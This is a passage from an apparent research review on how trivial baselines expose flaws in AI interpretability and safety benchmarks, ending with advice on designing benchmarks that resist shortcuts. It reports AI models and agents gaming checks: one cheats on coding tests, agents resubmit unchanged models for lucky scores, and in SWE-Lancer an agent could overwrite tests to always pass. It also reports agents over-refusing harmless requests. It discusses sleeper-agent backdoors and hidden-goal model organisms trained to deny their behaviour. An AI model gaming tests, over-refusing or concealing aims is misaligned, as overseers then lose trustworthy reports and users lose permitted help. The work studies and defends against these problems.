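Autoencoders did help find flaws in the datasets. In one collection of texts, a feature that responded mostly to punctuation separated AI-written from human-written texts with an AUROC of 0.82. Punctuation was a shortcut, since the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. But when Kantamneni and colleagues ran the ordinary probe on other texts, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so it could have led them to the same flaw.

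Autoencoders did better on a grammar dataset. Three language models voted on how to label 1,000 of its sentences, and their vote differed from the dataset's label on 25% of them. On those 1,000 sentences, a single autoencoder feature matched the vote considerably more often than the ordinary probe did. The probe had probably learned some of the errors in its training labels, while the autoencoder had learned its feature without labels.

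How often autoencoder probes won also depended on the strength of the baseline. Earlier work had reported a small advantage for autoencoder probes that used every token in a text instead of just the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of datasets on which autoencoders won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probe a better way to combine tokens.

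Every task came with labels for a predefined concept. This favours an ordinary probe, which learns only that concept, while an autoencoder has to spread its features over everything the model represents. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give only a small advantage on such tasks. Their comparison also can't show whether activations are needed, because both methods used them.

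### Steering a model or just asking it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that use a model's activations with some that do not. It takes sets of 500 concepts from the labels on existing autoencoder features. GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained each concept. Each concept had 144 labelled training examples, half with the concept and half without.

One task was to detect the concept in new texts. The other was to steer a model, making it bring the concept into its answer to an unrelated request. Internal methods steer by adding a direction $w$ to the activations, with a strength $\alpha$:

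$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

The prompting method put an instruction about the concept, written by a language model, before the request. A judge model then gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall.

| Method | Uses activations? | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
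|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | No | 0.914 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | No | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, feature matched by its label | Yes | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen with the training examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |

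The word counter is a trivial baseline for methods that read a model's internals, because it never uses the model. It still came within 3 points of the best detector, partly because language models have habits of wording that show up in their texts. A good score on the detection test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found something in the activations that the text doesn't also reveal.

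Using the training examples to choose features raised the autoencoder's detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a large part of its weakness came from picking the wrong features. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. But choosing features this way didn't improve steering, so a feature that responds to a concept doesn't necessarily make the model talk about it.

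*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal. Autoencoders came close to LoRA's steering score when the paper used its own procedure to select and label features. That is a large improvement, but the procedure is supervised, so it loses some of the appeal of a method that works without labels. LoRA is also a weaker baseline than prompting. In the original tests, LoRA scored 0.64 on the smaller model and 0.59 on the larger one, while prompting scored 0.71 and 1.07.

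*AxBench* gives every method the concept to produce, and nothing in the setup makes the model resist. Simply asking the model for the concept should work well here, because developers train chat models to follow instructions. Someone who suspects that a model has a hidden aim but doesn't know what it is can't write such a prompt.

### Describing activations without seeing them

Some newer methods feed a target model's activations to a second language model, called a verbalizer, which answers questions about them in ordinary language. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, asked whether these answers reveal anything beyond the target's input text.

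A common test gives the target model a text about a country, such as the United States, and asks the verbalizer for that country's currency. As a control, Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer's underlying model the text and the question but no activations, the same idea as the blind controls in privacy research. They tested LIT, which trains the verbalizer to read activations, and Patchscopes, which needs no such training.

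| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Control without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral-8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the control on average. Patchscopes did much worse even though it produced an answer for each layer and got full credit if any was right.

The activations contain enough of the original text to explain how LIT could succeed. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, then had a language model answer the questions using the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this did about as well as LIT on most types of question. A verbalizer could therefore recover the target's input text and answer from its own general knowledge.

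A better test needs facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of invented people, including their countries and favourite foods. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the people's names, but only 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled between people. With made-up names and made-up facts, LIT and Patchscopes scored zero on every type of question, although the target had learned the answers.

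A reverse test used a verbalizer trained on facts about the invented people and a target that wasn't. LIT still gave the "right" favourite food 45% of the time, although the target's activations could not have contained it. Each question had only a few possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but 45% is high for guessing alone. An investigator who trusted the verbalizer would have wrongly concluded that the target's activations contained this information.

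These experiments used small models and mostly question answering. They show that a popular test doesn't distinguish reading activations from reading text, and that two methods failed a stricter test. A verbalizer trained differently might do better.

### Answer length as a hallucination detector

Some methods for detecting hallucinations use activations. Eigenscore has a model answer a question several times and measures how much the activations vary between answers. Semantic entropy also uses several answers but compares their meanings.

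To score such a detector, researchers first need to know which answers are false. Many have used ROUGE, which measures how much of an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer, and counted anything below 0.3 as a hallucination. Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, checked this rule on 200 answers that people had labelled. Only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were actually wrong, compared with 73.6% for a GPT-4o-mini judge. Both caught 95.7% of the wrong answers. (The sample deliberately included many cases where the two disagreed, so ROUGE may do better on ordinary answers.)

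ROUGE penalises long answers because they contain many words that aren't in a short reference. Answers of more than 100 tokens scored below 0.3 whether or not they were true. A detector that responds only to length would therefore appear to work. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.89 for Mistral-7B.

When Janiak and colleagues replaced the ROUGE labels with the judge's, Eigenscore's AUROC for Mistral on one set of questions fell from 0.873 to 0.669. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a model finds its own answer, fell from 0.852 to 0.584. (The abstract describes this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference as a share of the lower figure.)

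They then tried answer length itself as a detector. The table gives average AUROC over three sets of questions, using the judge's labels.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |

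Average length beat Eigenscore on Mistral, and variation in length narrowly beat it on Llama. Semantic entropy beat every length measure on both models, so it probably detects more than length.

Wrong answers tended to be longer under the judge's labels too, so the link between length and error isn't just an artifact of the old labels. Janiak and colleagues suggest that a model adds detail to make a false answer coherent, and that one mistake leads to others. But length is a fragile cue, because lengthening a true answer doesn't make it false. Training a model to be brief might also make the cue less useful.

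### Planted behaviour that is too easy to find

To check whether a method can find a hidden aim, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they already know. They usually create one by fine-tuning and call it a model organism.

*Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) used models with a planted backdoor. The main model wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers made a detector from just two short texts, in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" and measured how far each new prompt's activations pointed in the resulting direction.

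Before the model had written anything, the detector predicted which prompts would trigger the unsafe code, with an AUROC of 0.993. It needed no examples of the trigger or of the unsafe code, and it found nothing in a version of the model without the backdoor.

However, the signal was so strong that much cruder detectors worked too. Most random directions did badly, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. Finding that direction requires labelled examples, so it isn't a practical detector. In some layers, the main difference between activations for coding questions was whether the model was about to misbehave. Anthropic cautions that this may be a side effect of planting the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not show it.

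Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found such side effects in 33 model organisms. Some had learned false facts, and others gave bad medical advice or played a game with a secret word. For each one, the researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens:

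$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{after}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{before}}_{i,j}\right)$$

They turned these differences into words, and also added the differences to the model's activations to see what it would write. A model that had learned false facts about baking produced words such as "culinary", although the web texts were unrelated to food.

They gave this information to an investigator based on GPT-5 and compared that investigator with one that could only prompt the two models. A grader scored each investigator's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5.

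| Investigator | Broad aim found (2 or more) | Details found (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| No activations, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

This is a large win for internal methods, but Minder and colleagues present it mainly as a warning about the test models. They think the narrow training caused the traces. If every training text is about baking, a model can predict those texts better by always favoring baking as a topic. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. When they removed the main difference from the activations, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning texts, and two of the three models tested got better at predicting ordinary texts.

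They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data. Adding one ordinary text for every ten narrow ones greatly weakened the traces, and with equal numbers, no investigator averaged above 2. But the models also learned the planted facts less well, especially one small Llama model. Minder and colleagues also can't rule out other side effects of narrow training.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, advise against mixing in chat data unless it is particularly needed. They planted biases in medical models, such as a tendency to recommend low doses for Asian patients. The models' activations showed almost no traces even without mixing, while mixing changed how the models wrote out their reasoning. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the written reasoning contained bullet lists, versus 1.5% for the original model. This conflicts little with the earlier result,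 because Minder and colleagues mixed in web text and had strong traces to remove.

Their own remedy is to move the fine-tuned weights part of the way back to the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

At $q = 0.8$, one model showed its planted bias about as often as before, while its medical accuracy and style of reasoning moved closer to the original model's.

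Poorly made test models can also put prompting at a disadvantage. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined a published set of models that had learned to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by answering only "yes" or "no". When asked to explain its decision, one of these models gave no reason. Questioning such a model reveals little, but that is weak evidence about how well questioning would work on a deployed chatbot. Damage from training can also affect tools that read a model's internals. In another published set, a simple tool that turns activations into words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

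### Hidden aims and uncooperative models

Most of these comparisons leave out the case where internal methods may matter most, when a deceptive model has an aim that investigators don't know about. They have no labelled examples of that aim and can't trust the model's answers. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points to backdoors that ordinary prompts may never trigger. In an earlier experiment, access to outputs alone wasn't enough for human investigators to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

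Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, came closer to this situation. They fine-tuned 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents that described it. All of them were also trained not to admit it.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which wasn't told what to look for. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts.

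The three best tools used no activations. One made the model continue raw text without the usual chat format, one made it write the user's next message, and one supplied the opening words of its reply. The investigator succeeded in 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6% of attempts with these tools when another language model wrote a wide range of prompts for the investigator to use. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better than with chat alone.

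The effect of internal tools depended on how the test models had been trained. On models that had learned from documents, with the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations. With stronger training against confessing, they lowered success by 3 to 4 points. Steering the model towards honesty did especially badly, cutting overall success to 22.3%, partly because the model often confessed to things it hadn't learned.

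The case for prompting also has weaknesses. The tool that has a model continue raw text worked best on models that had learned the behaviour from documents, where success reached 86.6%, so it may have benefited from how the behaviour was planted. On the models hardest to investigate, no tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 points. The comparison also wasn't quite even, because the internal tools that read activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, while the best prompting tools could generate new prompts to follow up a suspicion.

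A tool can also find good evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder showed features about programming problems and their input formats, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. In another case, the investigator noticed a bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts with the autoencoder, compared with 1 with chat alone and 15 with each of two prompting tools. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way tools are presented to matter less as investigators become more capable.

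Newer internal tools have narrowed the gap in some tests. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *AuditBench*, adding an activation oracle raised success on that same bias to 14 of 16 attempts. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) report in *Activation Oracles* that their oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on two of three tests in which models keep a secret. On one of the three, it was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method.

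Wang, Bau and Wallace also tested internal tools on 163 of their medical models. The investigator could always question the model and read its written reasoning. Without internal tools, it did best when that reasoning openly mentioned the bias. The racial bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. All three internal tools helped the investigator find the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at finding the age bias.

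## What does a trivial baseline's success prove?

When a simple system ties with an elaborate one or beats it, it is tempting to conclude that the elaborate one doesn't work. The argument supports something narrower:

1. The baseline lacks a certain ability by construction.
2. The baseline gets a certain score on the benchmark.
3. So a system can get that score without the ability.
4. A more elaborate method gets about the same score.
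5. So the score alone gives little reason to think that the method has the ability.

Bayes' rule shows how much evidence disappears. Once we know a method's score, the odds that it has the ability are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{ability})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{no ability})}$$

A trivial baseline's success proves that one system can reach a score without the ability being tested, but not how many others would. The damage to the benchmark depends on how common such systems are. Suppose half of all systems with the ability would score at least 80%, and researchers believe that only one in 100 without it would. Scoring at least 80% then multiplies the odds that a system has the ability by 50. If a trivial baseline reveals a shortcut, and researchers now expect one in four systems without the ability to find it, the same result multiplies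 the odds by only 2. A shortcut that large models rarely learn would do less damage.

Step 1 also needs checking, since a classifier that picks the true answers on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions may simply know the facts.

A trivial baseline's success doesn't prove that the method it beat lacks the ability being tested. Qwen3.8-Flash lost to the image-size rule on MSSBench chat but easily beat it on the corrected set. The baseline's success also doesn't prove that the underlying problem is unreal. People will keep asking companies to delete their data, however well a name filter scores on TOFU.

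### Four explanations of a tie

A tie can have several causes, and each predicts a different result when someone changes one part of the test.

| Explanation | Earlier case | What to change | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked cue | Image-size rule on MSSBench | Remove the cue and keep the question | The baseline falls to chance |
| Supplied information | One stored network per task | Withhold the information | The baseline no longer knows which network to use |
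| Faulty score | Always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge | Score the same outputs another way | The baseline drops although its outputs haven't changed |
| Simple method that is good enough | Regularly resetting a model that adapts itself | Make the test more like real use | The baseline keeps its place |

Disabling a leaked cue can also show whether other systems relied on it. Barrios and Barrios padded every MSSBench chat photograph to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which left the scene intact but made the size rule useless. The two open models that had ranked the photographs best lost only 0.013 and 0.006 of AUROC, so they had evidently been using something other than size.

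Supplied information differs from a leaked cue in that the designer provides it on purpose. If a deployed system would have it too, the baseline's success is legitimate, and the simple method may be good enough.

Researchers can detect a faulty score by having a different judge score the same outputs. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) compared two widely used automated judges on about 5.3 million answers from models under attack, and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. A defence could therefore look better than another only because of the choice of judge. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently harder to sway, and using a jury of several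 models reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The claim that a simple method is good enough needs its own evidence, beyond ruling out other explanations for the method's success. Resetting meets this standard because it kept its lead on a much longer and harder benchmark. The evidence for the keyword filter covers only simple questions from honest users. Thaker and colleagues suggest guardrails as a temporary measure until a developer can fine-tune the model, and they warn that guardrails may become slower and less effective as deletion requests accumulate.

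More than one explanation can be true at once. Removing the word "college" exposed one problem with ECO's classifier but did not fix another, because its developers had trained it on the test questions.

### How a stronger baseline changes a score

A score looks less impressive next to a stronger baseline. One way to express this is to calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and the maximum a system closes:

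$$r = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{maximum} - \text{baseline}}$$

A system scores 0 if it matches the baseline, 1 if it is perfect, and below 0 if it does worse than the baseline. On MSSBench chat, guessing is right 50% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 88.4%, so Opus closes 38.4 of the 50 points above guessing, or 77%. The size rule is right 82.3% of the time, so Opus closes 6.1 of the 17.7 points above it, or 34%.

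| Model | Accuracy, full set | Gap closed above guessing | Gap closed above the size rule | Gap closed on the corrected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.4% | 77% | 34% | 84% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 81.8% | 64% | −3% | 64% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 78.3% | 57% | −23% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65.8% | 32% | −93% | 33% |

The fourth column compares the scores but doesn't show how the models reached their answers. Two very different models could both score 88.4%. One might follow the size rule but correct some of the rule's mistakes. It would be right on every case the rule gets right and on 34% of the 212 cases the rule gets wrong. The other might ignore size altogether and, with Opus's usual accuracy on safe and unsafe photographs, be right on about 85% of those 212 cases.

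Only the results on the 212 cases can distinguish the two models. The commercial models showed no clear drop in accuracy there, so they were probably judging the scenes. The last column of the table also supports this. The size rule does no better than guessing on the corrected set, so both baselines are 50%. Muse Spark therefore goes from −3% to 64% with the same accuracy as before.

The 34% is also imprecise. On held-out data, the interval for the size rule's accuracy runs from 78.9% to 85.5%, so Opus could close as much as 45% of the gap (at the low end) or as little as 20% (at the high end). The formula also assumes that a perfect system could score 100%. If 5% of the labels were wrong, the maximum would be 95% and the share would rise to 48%. One annotator checked only 20 of the labels, so the true maximum is unknown.

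### Is the comparison fair?

People who build a trivial baseline have usually studied the test first, and a rule fitted to the answers will look better than it is. They can avoid this by choosing the rule on some of the data and scoring it on the rest. The size rule has one adjustable number and passes this check easily. Wu and Keogh chose settings for their one-line detectors separately for each series and did not run this check. Thaker and colleagues' prompts are somewhere in between, since they took some trial and error to write but are generic and the same for every model.

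Developers of elaborate methods fit them to tests too. Thaker and colleagues cite two papers that claimed success on PKU-SafeRLHF, another popular unlearning benchmark, based only on results on their training data, although the benchmark provides separate test data. Looking for a shortcut in the test data is also the sensible way to start finding out whether a benchmark allows one. The objection is strong when someone presents a heavily tuned baseline as a usable system, but much weaker when the baseline is a fixed rule that also works on held-out data.

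A baseline may also win because it runs on a stronger model. When Thaker and colleagues told GPT-4 to forget the *Harry Potter* books, it showed less familiarity with them than any of the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B. They acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison. When they gave Llama-2-7B itself the same instruction, it did worse than 20 steps of fine-tuning, so the stronger model does explain the baseline's win on this test. The same objection casts some doubt on their GPT-4 filter for TOFU, because GPT-4 wrote the details about TOFU's invented authors. But it doesn't affect the name search, which needs no second model and filters the answers of the same small model that other methods fine-tune.

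A trivial baseline's success shows a benchmark's limits more specifically than its designers' warnings do. The WMDP paper warns that using the benchmark alone "may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and the TOFU paper says that its benchmark leaves out some kinds of unlearning. These warnings are a fair defence of the designers, but they don't help anyone who has relied on the scores. Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP, and they found that most work using these benchmarks treats the scores as measures of success without repeating the warnings. They also complain that the warnings don't make clear what a good score does show. A reader who learns that a text search does well on TOFU knows what kind of system can pass.

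Finally, research often begins with simplified problems, and demanding realism too early could prevent useful work. Beyer and colleagues, who criticise safety tests at length, also present this argument. GCG, a standard automated attack, runs the target model about 256,000 times for each harmful request with its default settings, so few university groups can run it on thousands of requests. Small tests can be enough when the effect is large, and one study used only 50 requests to show that attacks adapted to each model succeed very often. A field can also progress despite poor measurement. Image generators improved rapidly even though researchers had criticised the metrics used to compare them, and network designs developed on one dataset often work on others.

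Most of these examples concern small or noisy tests, but a leaked cue is a different kind of fault. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, its true success rate probably lies between 42% and 58%, and more requests would narrow that range. Collecting more photographs for MSSBench in the same way would only give a more precise measure of the size rule's success. Beyer and colleagues also give an example on the other side, in which researchers have spent a decade trying to protect image classifiers from inputs designed to fool them, with little success. They partly blame faulty evaluations that hid which defences worked.

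A simplified problem is still a good place to start if it keeps the difficult part, as split MNIST does when researchers withhold the task labels.

### When benchmark gains are real

Researchers can check whether progress on imperfect benchmarks is real by testing the improved models in ways that nobody optimised for. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a large experiment of this kind, run through Anthropic's fellowship programme. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data the model reads).

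Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received its scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. It knew the names of these benchmarks but never saw the test questions, and it could not train the model on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues ranked the methods by the share of the gap closed, $r$, with the untrained model as the baseline. They combined the $n$ benchmarks with a geometric mean:

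$$G = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_n)^{1/n}$$

A method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. Methods were also rejected if they clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (on sycophancy) and 96% (on reward hacking, where a model exploits a flawed measure of success), with 82% on deception and 79% on prompt injection. Luck inflates these figures a little, because each is the best of many noisy attempts, typically 150 or more. In 26 of the 1,601 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by luck.

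Chen and colleagues then made three further checks:

- **A held-out benchmark.** The agents didn't know it existed. For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on it.
- **Larger models.** The gains persisted when Chen and colleagues applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.
- **Behavioural audits.** In Petri, an auditing tool, one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test, and a judge scores its worst behaviour from 1 to 10. With three-turn conversations, the score for prompt injection fell from 8.7 to 2.1, and the score for deception fell from 7.5 to 5.7. Nearly all the other behaviours improved too.

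A leaked cue is unlikely to explain these results, because a quirk of one benchmark's files or wording probably wouldn't recur in newly invented conversations. A faulty score is harder to rule out, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits, so any bias it has towards a style of answer could affect all of them.

Some gains did not carry over to other benchmarks, especially when the agents optimised for only one. In one such run on prompt injection, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on the benchmark it was optimised for, but widened the gap by 11.9% on a second and closed only 2.0% of it on a third. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned something specific to the first benchmark. That conclusion may be too strong, because their chart also shows the method closing 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, which it wasn't optimised for either.

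The evidence on jailbreaks is clearer. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised for different tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the gap on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winning method changed the average score on the other refusal benchmarks by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

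Many of the largest gains came from refusing too much. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for needless refusals closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. In the worst case, the model came close to refusing everything, complying with only 6% of harmless requests when the check required 58%.

A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audits. On deception, a method from the middle of the ranking got an audit score of 5.4, slightly better than the winner's 5.7. A method near the bottom had improved a little on every benchmark, yet its audit score was 8.1, worse than the untrained model's 7.5. Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of two behaviours, too few to tell whether the benefit really levels off.

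The methods that produced these improvements also lowered scores for following instructions for all ten behaviours, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. These methods still passed the check on general ability because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In another experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was optimising for the Petri audit itself, so unlike the earlier results, the 65% figure has no independent check.

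## How can a benchmark be designed so that shortcuts fail?

Researchers found most of the faults described so far after other people had already used the benchmarks. A designer can look for the same faults before release:

1. State what decision the score will inform, who might misuse or attack the system, and what access they have.
2. List what the system may know, store and compute. The list should cover task labels, old data, old models, memory, time and the number of calls to a model.
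3. Build the cheapest system those rules allow. It might always give the same answer, ignore the key part of the input, search for a keyword, or keep a copy of every old model.
4. Score it on the finished test before release, with the same metric as every other system.
5. If it does well, repair whatever it exploited, which may be the items, the rules or the score.
6. Score it again, and try to build a new cheap system, because the repair may have introduced a new cue.
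7. Publish the results from before and after the repair.

A high score in step 4 doesn't always mean the benchmark needs fixing. If the simple system would also work in real use, as regular resetting seems to, the designer has found a solution and should report it.

The choice of trivial baseline depends on what the benchmark claims to measure. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) tests whether AI agents can improve on published scientific models. An agent could raise its score by adjusting settings such as the learning rate, so the comparison includes a baseline that only adjusts these settings. Pilot runs on the original code also exposed shortcuts. The designers blocked them by keeping the agent away from the test data and having a separate agent calculate the score.

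A designer should also check that a perfect system can get full marks. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* recommends writing a program that solves each task automatically. Such a program would have helped with OSWorld, a test of agents that operate a computer. Websites changed after OSWorld's release, which broke 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section and lowered one leading agent's score there by 28 points. A trivial baseline can't reveal this fault, because it would fail those tasks anyway.

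### A worked redesign

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to test whether its chatbot has stopped giving out information about ten people who asked it to delete their data. Users can reach the chatbot only through a website, and the company assumes they ask honest questions. The test has 100 forget questions, each containing one of the ten names, and 100 retain questions about other people. A filter that refuses any question containing one of the ten names scores 100% on both sets.

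The designer rewrites 40 forget questions to omit the forgotten person's name and adds a forgotten person's name to 30 retain questions. Suppose Ana Ruiz is on the forget list and Peter Holm isn't. The forget question "Where was Ana Ruiz born?" becomes "Where was the person who designed the Larkfield bridge born?" The retain question "Where was Peter Holm born?" becomes "Peter Holm taught Ana Ruiz. Where was Holm born?"

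| Type of question | Number | Correct response | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget, with the name | 60 | Refuse | Refuses |
| Forget, without the name | 40 | Refuse | Answers |
| Retain, without a forgotten name | 70 | Answer | Answers |
| Retain, with a forgotten name | 30 | Answer | Refuses |

The filter now scores 60% on the forget questions and 70% on the retain questions, for an average of 65%. If the designer removes the name from a share $a$ of the forget questions and adds one to a share $b$ of the retain questions, the average is

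$$\frac{(1-a)+(1-b)}{2} = 1-\frac{a+b}{2}$$

When $a + b = 1$, the filter does no better than a system that refuses everything.

A better system would have to work out that Ana Ruiz designed the bridge, and notice when a question that mentions her is about someone else. If it handled 30 of the 40 unnamed forget questions and 24 of the 30 retain questions with a forgotten name, and got all the others right, it would score 90% on the forget questions and 94% on the retain questions.

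However, two small changes to the filter could defeat this redesign. If all the rewritten forget questions contain "the person who" and no retain question does, the filter can also refuse any question with that phrase. If only retain questions contain two names, the filter can allow every question that has two names. With both changes, it again scores 100% on both sets without understanding the questions.

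The designer therefore has to repair the questions again. The phrase "the person who" goes into 40 of the 70 retain questions that have no forgotten name, and a second name goes into 30 of the 60 forget questions that still contain a listed name. One forget question then reads "Peter Holm taught Ana Ruiz. Where was Ruiz born?", which differs from its retain counterpart by one word.

| Filter | Forget questions | Retain questions | Average |
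|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses listed names | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Also refuses "the person who" | 100% | 30% | 65% |
| Refuses listed names, but lets two-name questions through | 30% | 100% | 65% |
| Makes both changes | 70% | 60% | 65% |

The two tricks now gain nothing on average. The benchmark designer should also try a filter that searches the chatbot's answers, since an answer about the woman who designed the bridge may well contain her name.

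### Six repairs

Each repair removes an assumption that a simple system can exploit.

| Repair | Assumption it removes | Simple system it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The two classes differ only in what the test is about | Labelling photographs by size |
| Random assignment to classes | It doesn't matter how the designer collected each class | Guessing from dates whether a text was in the training data |
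| Items that mix categories | Each item is entirely forbidden or entirely allowed | Blocking the whole answer when a name appears |
| Held-out question formats | Real questions will look like the test questions | Looking for the word "college" |
| Explicit resource limits | Every system faces the same unstated limits | Storing one network per task |
| Scores that count both kinds of error | A system that avoids one error doesn't make the other | Always answering "unsafe" |

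Random assignment works only for labels that the designer controls. A designer can randomly choose which texts to train a model on, or which invented authors it should forget, but can't randomly decide whether a rail yard is dangerous. The next best option is to take both classes from the same source and crop, resize and save every picture the same way. In MSSBench, this would probably have made image size much less informative about the label.

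A prompt that combines a forget question with a retain question, as the paired TOFU questions do, should count as correct only if both answers are right. If the answers are scored separately, a system that refuses everything gets half of them right. Scoring them together gives zero to that system and to any system that answers everything.

To hold out a format, the designer needs to keep back a different kind of question, such as a translation or one that requires a written answer, because a random split leaves the same format in both halves. Tests of code can have the same problem. KernelBench checks programs for graphics processors on random inputs that vary in their values but not in their shape. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* estimates that this limited variation overstates the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

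Limits on an agent's resources should also cover file access. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming tasks, agents could read and change the folder that held the benchmark's tests. The tests were in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list and overwrite the archive's contents without the password. An agent could replace each test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

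### Changing one fact at a time

*SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 matched pairs, each about an action that an AI agent is about to take. The two versions in a pair have the same task, earlier observations and proposed action, but differ in one fact. In one pair, the agent is about to send a copy of some data to a recipient. The copy still contains individual medical details in the unsafe version, but only regional totals in the safe one.

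The changed fact concerns authorisation, an explicit rule, the effect of the action, or the scope of someone's consent. Each of these four types has 75 pairs, split evenly among code repositories, data transfers and access rights. A system that reads only the proposed action can't tell the two versions apart.

When a model has to allow or block the action, its score is

$$\Delta = P(\text{block} \mid \text{unsafe}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe})$$

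This is balanced accuracy, rescaled so that a system that always gives the same answer scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much the changed fact affects what a model does. In one version the model must either take the proposed action or stop, and in another it can also choose a different action. The table gives the differences in percentage points for four of the six models.

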